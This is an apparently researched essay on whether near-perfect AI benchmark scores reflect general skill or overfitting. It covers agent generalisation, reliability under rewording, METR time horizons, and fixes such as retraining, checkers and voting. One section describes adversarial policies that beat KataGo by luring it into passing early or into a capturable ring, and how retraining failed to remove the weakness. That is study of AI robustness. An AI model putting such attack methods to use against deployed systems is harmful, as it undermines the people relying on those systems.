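An algorithm had searched for images that would make the correlation negative, so it is less surprising that some were found. To guard against a chance result, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and checked the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the result. However, the size of the subsets with a negative correlation varied a lot between datasets. In a dataset of objects drawn in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images. The published abstract says that the overall positive correlation "can be an artifact"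 of combining different kinds of examples, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's claim that it often is.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce a negative correlation between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on different inputs. This is another reason to worry about wrong answer keys, because a model that learns to fit the errors may have to use irrelevant details, which can mislead it on other inputs.

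Published benchmarks may be a poor guide to how often a buyer should expect a downward slope. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many of them show an upward line because their shifted data do not include changes that make shortcuts harmful. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to find cows can do well in any country where cows stand on grass, but fail when a cow is on a beach. If so, the strong correlations show that many changes are harmless, without establishing that a move to a particular new hospital or group of customers will be.

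### Language models and agents

Some evidence from language models suggests that gains carry over, at least to mildly changed inputs. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found that task performance explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently models answered when questions were changed without altering their meaning. They warn that this may not hold for changes of meaning or for work with software tools.

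Gains carry over less well when the inputs change more. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one simulated environment at a time, then tested them in that environment and four others. The five environments covered online shopping, question answering with a search engine, household chores, crafting items in a game and moving around a grid.

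| Model and training environment | Success there, before and after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, household chores | 13.2%, 91.8% | +4.9 points |
| 7B, household chores | 26.6%, 92.0% | +3.1 points |
| 7B, shopping | 28.6%, 86.5% | +4.8 points |
| 7B, crafting | 33.6%, 80.9% | +6.7 points |
| 7B, grid | 67.0%, 88.8% | −3.2 points |

The gains were large in the training environment and small elsewhere. In one case, training on the grid cut the 7B model's success at shopping from 28.6% to 10.3%. But the agents learned more than the specific tasks they trained on. When the 7B model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its success on hard ones in the same environment rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

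This suggests that a support agent trained on easy returns could get better at difficult returns in the same shop but improve little at using another company's software. Xi and colleagues got better overall results by training on several environments, one after another or mixed together. Leading commercial agents may also benefit if their training is broad enough, and results for two small models trained on one environment cannot show how far those agents' skills extend.

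A less realistic training environment can broaden an agent's skill more than a realistic one. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes, carried over to a simulated science laboratory better than training on more realistic household chores did. The paper attributes stronger transfer to environments that have more information to track and require more complex planning. Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance elsewhere, even when it did not raise the score in the training environment. A developer who watched only that score could therefore remove the reasoning step without noticing the harm to performance on other tasks.

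In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were already almost perfect at their training task. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to do map searches and calculations with a fixed set of software tools, one by imitating example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Then they changed one part of the task at a time. For example, they replaced a tool's name with a meaningless code, or made a tool multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and stated the new rule in its description. In other tests, a tool returned an error or nothing.

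Both versions got worse. The one trained by imitation tended to rely on familiar tool names and memorised sequences of steps. The one trained by reinforcement learning paid more attention to what the tools did but was poor at recognising tasks it could not complete, which Lv and colleagues attribute to a reward that encouraged it to reach an answer. As with the rebuilt image tests, the changed tasks may simply be harder, so the drop alone does not prove overfitting. But an agent that relies on a tool's old name when it can read the tool's description lacks part of the skill that its near-perfect score seemed to show.

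### Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest recent case in which AI systems scored high on a benchmark and also solved problems that nobody could have rehearsed. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems. The best score had been about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. The new score alone did not rule out leaked answers or training aimed closely at the test.

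OpenAI's models then proved results that were in no answer key. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents their proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies the central restriction conjecture of Stein and the equally central Kakeya conjecture, both in every dimension. The proof exists in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The models could not have recalled the proof, because none existed before, or passed the computer check by reproducing a marker's mistakes.

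This is strong evidence that the models can solve some problems far beyond the ones on their tests. Memorisation and familiarity with a format therefore probably don't explain all of the rise in mathematics scores. But the evidence does not show how much of the last few points on FrontierMath came from skill, because narrow tuning could also raise the score of a model with real mathematical ability.

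Strong performance in mathematics also does not guarantee similar performance in other fields. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems about materials, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%. Specialised training in the field raised the score of a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 36.7% to 55.4%, statistically tying it with GPT-6 Astra. The small model may have learned a good deal of materials science, but few people would expect it to match GPT-6 Astra on an unrelated problem, and the two scores alone do not measure that difference.

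The proofs are weak evidence about reliability, because a mathematician needs only one correct proof. Models can try many approaches, and the proof checker rejects the ones that fail. In September, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* described OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

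If a single attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds (pass@k) is about 99.995%. Real agents share ideas and dead ends, so their attempts are not independent, but repeated search can still make a very unreliable prover very successful. The final result therefore doesn't show whether one attempt in two succeeds or one in a thousand.

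A support agent usually has nothing like the proof checker to stop a wrong refund before the customer receives it, so repeated search cannot make up for an unreliable first attempt.

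## Do high-scoring systems succeed every time, or only on one run and one wording?

Customers who ask a support agent for a refund each get one attempt and phrase the request in their own way. Most benchmarks score one run on one wording of each task. A 99% score could therefore come from an agent that does equally well on any run and any phrasing, or from one that would lose several points if testers rephrased the tasks. An agent that handles only the benchmark's wording has overfitted to it, even if it never saw the answers in training.

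### The Princeton study

At Princeton University, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other tasks came from the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes and cancels bookings for simulated customers. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues in 2025 had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. (OpenAI left the airline tasks out of its GPT-5.2 results for a similar reason.)

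The team ran each task five times, then ran it again with five rewordings, with tools that sometimes failed, and with data in changed formats. After each task it asked the agent how confident it was. From these runs it calculated twelve scores in four groups:

| Group | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
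| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate on average, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combination of the two called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Two of the twelve bear directly on whether a high score holds on every run and every wording. Outcome consistency is

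C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is always the same.

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

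### Faults, rewordings and larger models

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the study's scores, shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable.

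The agents coped better with tool faults than with rewording, with median scores on the tracker of 1.00 and 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, but the fault test was probably mild. It made 20% of tool calls fail, and in the published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. About one fault in ten remains after three retries, so the agent would see an error on roughly 2% of its calls.

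GPT-4o wrote the rewordings to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the reworded τ-bench tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can lead to a completely different search. The rewordings also did not always preserve a question's difficulty. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and the reworded version names Paris.

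Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, which the study attributes to their having more ways to solve a problem. Part of the difference may also arise because an agent that repeatedly fails the same task counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.71.

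The agents were also poor at recognising their own failures. The most accurate agent (80.0%) scored 0.54 for discrimination, the chance that it was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. This matters because an agent that could identify its last few failures could pass them to a person.

### What the overall score can hide

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of real work, and that they tried only one set of supporting software on each. Other software might give quite different results. They also turned off the randomness in the models' word choice where possible, so agents in ordinary use may vary more from one run to the next.

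The study's main limitation for judging the last percentages is that no agent on the tracker scored close to 95%. With 26 airline tasks, a single task that an agent always fails lowers its score by 3.8 points, so the test couldn't distinguish 99% from 99.5% even if agents scored that high. The study shows how agents with middling scores behave, and applying its results near 100% requires some care with the formulas.

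Suppose developers tune a support agent so that its success rate rises from 95% to 99.5%, and the remaining failures are scattered at random over all tasks. Outcome consistency over five runs would rise from about 0.85 to 0.98, but it makes up only a ninth of the overall score. If the agent always stated its true success rate as its confidence, its Brier score, which makes up a third, would rise from 0.95 to 0.995. With everything else unchanged, the overall score would rise by only about 0.03, so a tenfold drop in failures could look like a small improvement in reliability.

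The rewording score has a similar weakness because it is a ratio of success rates. An agent that scores 95% on the original tasks and 94% on reworded ones gets 0.99, as does an agent that scores 99.5% and 98.5%. But rewording raises the first agent's failures by a fifth, from 50 to 60 per thousand tasks, and triples the second's, from 5 to 15. The score also doesn't reflect that the second agent fails a quarter as often as the first on reworded tasks.

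Outcome consistency also can't vary much when accuracy is high. At 99% accuracy, it is at least 0.96 whether failures are scattered across tasks or always fall on the same ones. Pass^5 distinguishes these patterns more clearly, since it is 95% for scattered failures and 99% for repeated failures on the same tasks.

The gains are small partly because of how the team designed the scores. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they didn't want the scores to rise automatically with accuracy, because they cared more about how agents fail than how often. They concede that unpredictable failures might stop mattering if accuracy were high enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think that would take 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. Like Karpathy, they expect each additional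 nine of accuracy to be about as hard as the last.

So the slow rise in the overall score is not evidence that recent accuracy gains came from overfitting. The drops under rewording are better evidence of overfitting, since an agent that understands a request should not need one particular phrasing.

### Accessibility

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied rewording in more detail in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*. Their basic measure is accessibility, the probability that a model answers a question correctly when the wording varies but the meaning stays the same. If a model gets six of eight equivalent wordings right, the question's estimated accessibility is 75%.

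The study tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, covering facts, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and other models rejected any version that changed the meaning. People who checked 1,072 pairs of wordings agreed with those decisions 97% to 98% of the time. The mathematics test GSM8K supplied 902 questions, with a median of seven wordings each.

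A model's results form what the paper calls a reliability curve:

R(τ) = share of questions with accessibility of at least τ

When τ is just above 0, the curve gives the share of questions that the model solves under at least one wording. When τ is 1, it gives the share solved under every wording. The area under the curve is the mean accessibility, the chance of success on a random question in a random wording.

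Two further measures apply the ideas of pass@k and pass^k to different wordings instead of repeated runs. If A is the accessibility of a question, then

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k random wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all k succeed.

Take two invented models with the same average on a 100-question test:

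| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 96 questions at 100%, 4 at 0% | 80 questions at 100%, 20 at 80% |
| Mean accessibility | 96% | 96% |
| Solved under every wording | 96% | 80% |
| Access@5 | 96% | almost 100% |
| Reliable@5 | 96% | 86.6% |

Model A can't solve four questions but always gets the rest right. Model B can solve every question but sometimes fails on 20 of them because of how they are worded. B is the better choice for a company whose software can check answers and try again. For a company that sends each answer straight to a customer, the two are equally accurate on average, but A's failures are easier to handle because testers can find the four kinds of request it can't do and send them to a person.

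Their reliability curves cross once. A's is flat at 96%, while B's stays at 100% until τ reaches 0.8 and then drops to 80%. Faghih and colleagues prove that when two curves have the same area under them and cross once, the model whose curve is higher at the right end is at least as good on Reliable@k for every k, and the other model is at least as good on Access@k.

### Models with similar scores

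Four of the models tested on GSM8K scored within 2.8 percentage points of each other on the original wording, and they solved nearly the same share of questions under at least one wording. But the share they solved under every wording differed by up to 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.7).

On BFCL, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same mean accessibility. But GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5, so each model was clearly better for a different kind of use.

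Such reversals are common but usually small. In 62 of 118 pairs of models with mean accessibilities within two points of each other, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. Both differences exceeded two points in only 11 of those pairs, and both were statistically significant in only eight.

Many benchmark failures also depended on the wording. Of the GSM8K questions that the median model failed in their original form, it solved 64% under at least one other wording and 28% under most other wordings. Of the questions it originally solved, it failed 18% under at least one other wording. A developer who fixed only the recorded failures would miss those cases, because the benchmark had marked them correct.

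Some of this variation would have occurred without any rewording, because a model can give different answers to identical questions. To separate the two effects, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question, five times each, on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers disagreed more often across wordings than across repeats of one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the disagreement rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats.

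The chance that all five attempts succeed was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. Testers who calculate pass^k from repeated runs of one prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable a system is for customers, who word the same request in different ways.

Errors in the rewordings could also have made models look more sensitive than they are. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of the pairs. If each disagreement was a bad rewording and they were spread evenly, about one question in seven would have at least one, which is a large share compared with the 20% of questions on which the median model's result depended on the wording. GSM8K also has many ambiguous questions, which may lose their natural reading when reworded. But the models all answered the same wordings, so bad ones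 can't easily explain an 11-point difference between models with similar scores.

### Do gains survive rewording?

If developers had fitted models to a benchmark's exact wording, accuracy should rise on that wording but not on others. On GSM8K, moving to the next larger model in the same family raised average accuracy from 88.0% to 94.6% and the share of questions solved under every wording from 67.7% to 81.0%. That share rose by more than accuracy in all ten such steps, so these gains near the top were not confined to the published wording.

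After those steps, the models still did slightly better on the original wording, averaging 94.6% on it and 92.6% over all wordings, or 54 failures per thousand compared with 74. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, though, the larger models did slightly better over all wordings than on the original.

Even tuning the instructions for a benchmark could produce gains that survived rewording. Two automatic methods for improving prompts raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 49.0% to 56.7%, and mean accessibility rose by about as much, from 46.2% to 54.6%. The same methods lowered both figures on GSM8K. But TruthfulQA scores were still far from perfect, so this result does not show that gains from tuning away the last few failures would also survive rewording.

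Accuracy can also rise while dependability falls. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording fell by 4.4 points.

Rewording mostly leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Faghih and colleagues compared model rankings by ordinary accuracy and by mean accessibility using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.90 and 0.99, and even at 0.90 the rankings agree on about 95% of pairs. They cite a 2025 study by Lunardi and colleagues that also found broad rankings largely unchanged by rewording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' finding that better models answer more consistently fits these results.

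A benchmark is therefore a good guide to which of two models is better when their scores are far apart, but a weaker one when they differ by only a few points. In 40 of the 164 pairs whose accuracies were within three points, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it solved under every wording, although the difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those 40.

The two groups also tested different kinds of models. Faghih and colleagues tested 21, of which 15 are open models with at most 32 billion parameters and six are OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and small versions of later ones. The Princeton study tested leading models of early 2026, and most of them handled reworded airline requests well. Sensitivity to wording may have shrunk further since then, at least on tasks with few possible actions.

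Testing two wordings of half the questions takes no more runs than testing one wording of all of them. On four of the six benchmarks, this method estimated the shares to within five points at least 95% of the time. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one on GSM8K, but not to distinguish a share of 95% from one of 99%.

### Success rates on longer tasks

A system's success rate also depends on how long its tasks are. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed at a given rate. METR's main figure is the horizon for a 50% success rate.

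A system with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures, like Model A's, therefore happened on every run, and running the same task again would not have helped.

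To estimate what a 50% horizon implies for higher success rates, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, so its success rate halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for success rate p is

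T(p) = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where a constant failure rate would give 19. Ord considered that gap within the margin of error. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, while a constant failure rate would give nearly four.

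The size of that shortfall depends partly on METR's choice of curve. METR assumes that the success rate on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. As an experiment, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

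Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In an analysis of METR's data, Gus Hamilton found that for every model, the chance of failing per minute declines as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts this result. In Hamilton's version, the ratio ln(p)/ln(0.5) is raised to the power 1/k, where k is about 0.6 for AI agents. (A value of 1 would give a constant rate.) A declining rate makes agents better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. For the example of a model with a 27-hour horizon, the two versions predict:

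| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Both columns extrapolate far beyond the data. According to Ord, Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well, but their predicted 99% horizons differ roughly twentyfold, so he calls those horizons "deeply uncertain". The difference matters because, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, since mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

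If horizons keep growing, high success rates on today's tasks will follow. Once models succeed on half the tasks of a given length, the 50% horizon has to double about six more times before they reach 99% on those tasks under the constant-rate model, and about ten more times under the declining-rate model. At METR's early-2025 estimate of one doubling every seven months, which Ord used, this would take roughly four and six years, respectively. Faster growth would shorten both periods in proportion. Neither forecast assumes that developers repair individual failures. In both, the last gains in reliability come from general improvement, which would count as competence if it extended beyond METR's kinds of task, mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

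A few tasks can change the estimates considerably. Around 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Most of the drop came from a handful of optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 generally does well on, so METR suspects that the small number of tasks explains it. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on them.

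METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks than the roughly 230 it has, and most would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. Its existing time estimates are already rough, with four in five individual human attempts falling within about a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. Broken tasks also make this hard to check, as they do on other benchmarks where scores are near 100%.

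## How are the last failures removed, and do the fixes work on cases they were not built for?

Developers who need 99.5% reliability soon can't wait for general improvements in models, so they work on the failures they have already seen. They write rules, retrain the model on its mistakes, build practice tasks that resemble the evaluation, add checks and voting, or pass difficult cases to people. Any of these might raise a support agent's test score from 95% to 99.5%, but their effects on how it handles unforeseen requests should be very different.

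### Hand-written rules

A rule is ordinary program code that overrides the model under a stated condition. For example, a rule can block refunds above the purchase price. If the condition covers a whole kind of failure, the rule prevents that failure on every input, including inputs nobody tested, but it does not prevent other kinds of failure.

Experiments with the board game Go show both effects. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which normally plays far better than any human. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points.

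The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The protected program was about as strong as before and won all 1,000 games against the adversary. But when the team repeated the attack on the protected version, they got a second adversary that lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it plays well above human strength. (Each step adds one position to the tree of continuations that the program examines before it moves.) The second adversary did just as well against the original program, so the rule had not caused this weakness.

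### Retraining on known failures

Developers can also collect the cases that a system got wrong, add them or close variants to its training data, and train it until it gets them right. The score rises because the system now handles cases like those. Unlike adding a rule, retraining might also teach the system a general skill that the failed cases all required.

The ring attack is a good test of whether it does. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, and people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack, so a program that had learned how ring-shaped groups work should cope with any variant.

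In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions where the attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program at 32 search steps per move. Even with no search, the program won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 search steps per move, using a slightly different ring.

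Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more than twice as many attack games. They ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. They also built a Go program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual kind was causing the blind spot. The table shows how often the adversaries won.

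| Defence | Old adversaries | New adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | 0% | 91% at 512 search steps, with a new trick; 65% at 4,096, with a ring |
| More attack positions (May 2024) | – | 56% at 65,536 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single digits | 42% at 65,536 steps; another won 81% at 512 but 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% at 65,536 steps |

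Retraining removed nearly all the known failures but left much of the weakness. Most of the new attacks were still rings, differing from the old ones only in their size or the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues note that these differences look subtle to people and barely affect how hard the attack is to stop. A test using only the old attacks would have shown an almost perfect repair, so most of that gain was overfitting.

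Some of the protection did carry over to new attacks. After the nine rounds, one new adversary was winning only 4% of games at 4,096 search steps when its training stalled, whereas the original adversary had beaten the original KataGo 97% of the time at that setting. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect the program fully. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power in their experiment as training the defence.

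Unlike ordinary opponents, these adversaries also searched deliberately for weaknesses. The results therefore apply more directly to a fraudster who keeps probing a support agent than to a customer with an odd request. For the customer's request, a patch that covers most natural variants may be enough.

A recent human victory over KataGo provides little evidence about whether the ring attack still works, because the human won the deciding game mainly by avoiding fights and securing territory. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game Shin also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

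### Training tasks modelled on the evaluation

Reinforcement learning trains models on practice tasks that people choose. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, suspects that these choices help explain why models do better on evaluations than in real work.

Sutskever made the argument in a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. He began with the puzzle that models pass hard evaluations, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains.

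Sutskever's explanation has two parts. The first is how companies choose training tasks. Pre-training, the early stage of a model's training, uses as much text as possible, so nobody has to select much. For reinforcement learning, he had heard that every company has teams building new practice environments. Researchers want good scores at release, so they take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. The second is that models generalise much worse than people. If they generalised well, practice on tasks resembling an evaluation would also teach the broader skill, and the choice of tasks would matter less.

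Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more.

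The comparison is more convincing about how to interpret scores than about the effects of practice. Ten thousand hours of practice make a competition result weaker evidence of general talent, because practice alone could explain it, but they need not make anyone worse at other programming. Similarly, a 99% score is better evidence of general skill for a support agent that had little preparation than for one that needed thousands of practice conversations, although both may handle returns equally well.

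Patel asked whether pre-training might be like the 10,000 hours of practice, only spread over far more subjects. As remedies, he suggested training on a wider range of tasks or finding a method that lets a model learn more from each one. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pre-training data, so a mistake might simply occur where the data offered little support.

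Comparing released models is a poor way to test his argument. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) points out that developers trained these models with different algorithms and settings, and often with data from several fields, so it is hard to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Experiments that train copies of one model on different tasks give clearer evidence.

The experiments by Xi and colleagues, described earlier, support the claim about weak generalisation. Small models trained in one environment improved greatly there but little in others, and one became much worse at shopping after training on a grid game. The comparison with students leaves out this kind of harm. Narrow training did help with some tasks it had not included, since training on easy shopping tasks also improved performance on hard ones.

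Attempts to protect a model's other skills can also have drawbacks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports that preparatory training on a mixture of fields helped models keep earlier skills during reinforcement learning, but weakened generalisation to fields outside the mixture. If developers chose that mixture with popular evaluations in mind, published scores could hold steady while performance in other fields fell. The paper recommends slightly randomising the practice environment to improve generalisation.

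These experiments do not test the other half of Sutskever's argument, that companies model their training tasks on evaluations. Karpathy also describes teams building training environments close to the benchmarks, but both accounts are informed opinions without published data. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that Sutskever's comparison of two students does not apply to every field. After reaching very high benchmark scores, OpenAI's models proved open conjectures, which is closer to the career expected of the second student.

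### Retries and automatic checkers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers. Suppose that an agent is right 95% of the time, and a checker rejects nine in ten wrong answers but no right ones. After each rejection, the agent tries again. If the tries are independent, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.5%

The system's reliability therefore rises from 95% to 99.5%, although the agent itself is no more skilled. The gain will carry over to new inputs if the checker works on them. Code that compares a refund with the price in the database applies the same test to any product, but a checker built to spot last month's mistakes may miss new kinds of mistakes.

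Retries help only when the agent sometimes succeeds on the task. If the same 5% of tasks fail every time, each retry produces another wrong answer that the checker might accept. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and judges each one independently, it will have accepted a wrong answer on 27% of those tasks after three tries (1 − 0.9³). The other 73% end with no answer, so the failure is visible and a company could pass those cases to a person. More retries would only increase the number of wrong answers that reach customers.

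### Voting

If no reliable checker exists, developers can ask several systems and take the majority answer. When three independent systems are each right 95% of the time, the probability that at least two are right is

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3%

Voting would thus cut failures from 50 per thousand to about 7. But suppose all three systems fail in the same way on 3% of requests, perhaps because a shop rule is ambiguous, and their other failures are independent. Each system still fails on 50 requests per thousand, but the majority now fails on about 31. If all the failures have shared causes, voting leaves the failure rate at 50 per thousand.

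Long before language models, software engineers tried to address this problem with N-version programming, in which separate people each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The method was expensive, but people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

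Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of a million random tests.

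If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255. One of the California programs failed all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed. A three-way vote that included both programs and compared complete outputs could therefore never do better than the Virginia program alone.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by examining the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the more unusual mistakes first. If testing does remove unusual mistakes first, voting helps least with the failures that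 remain.

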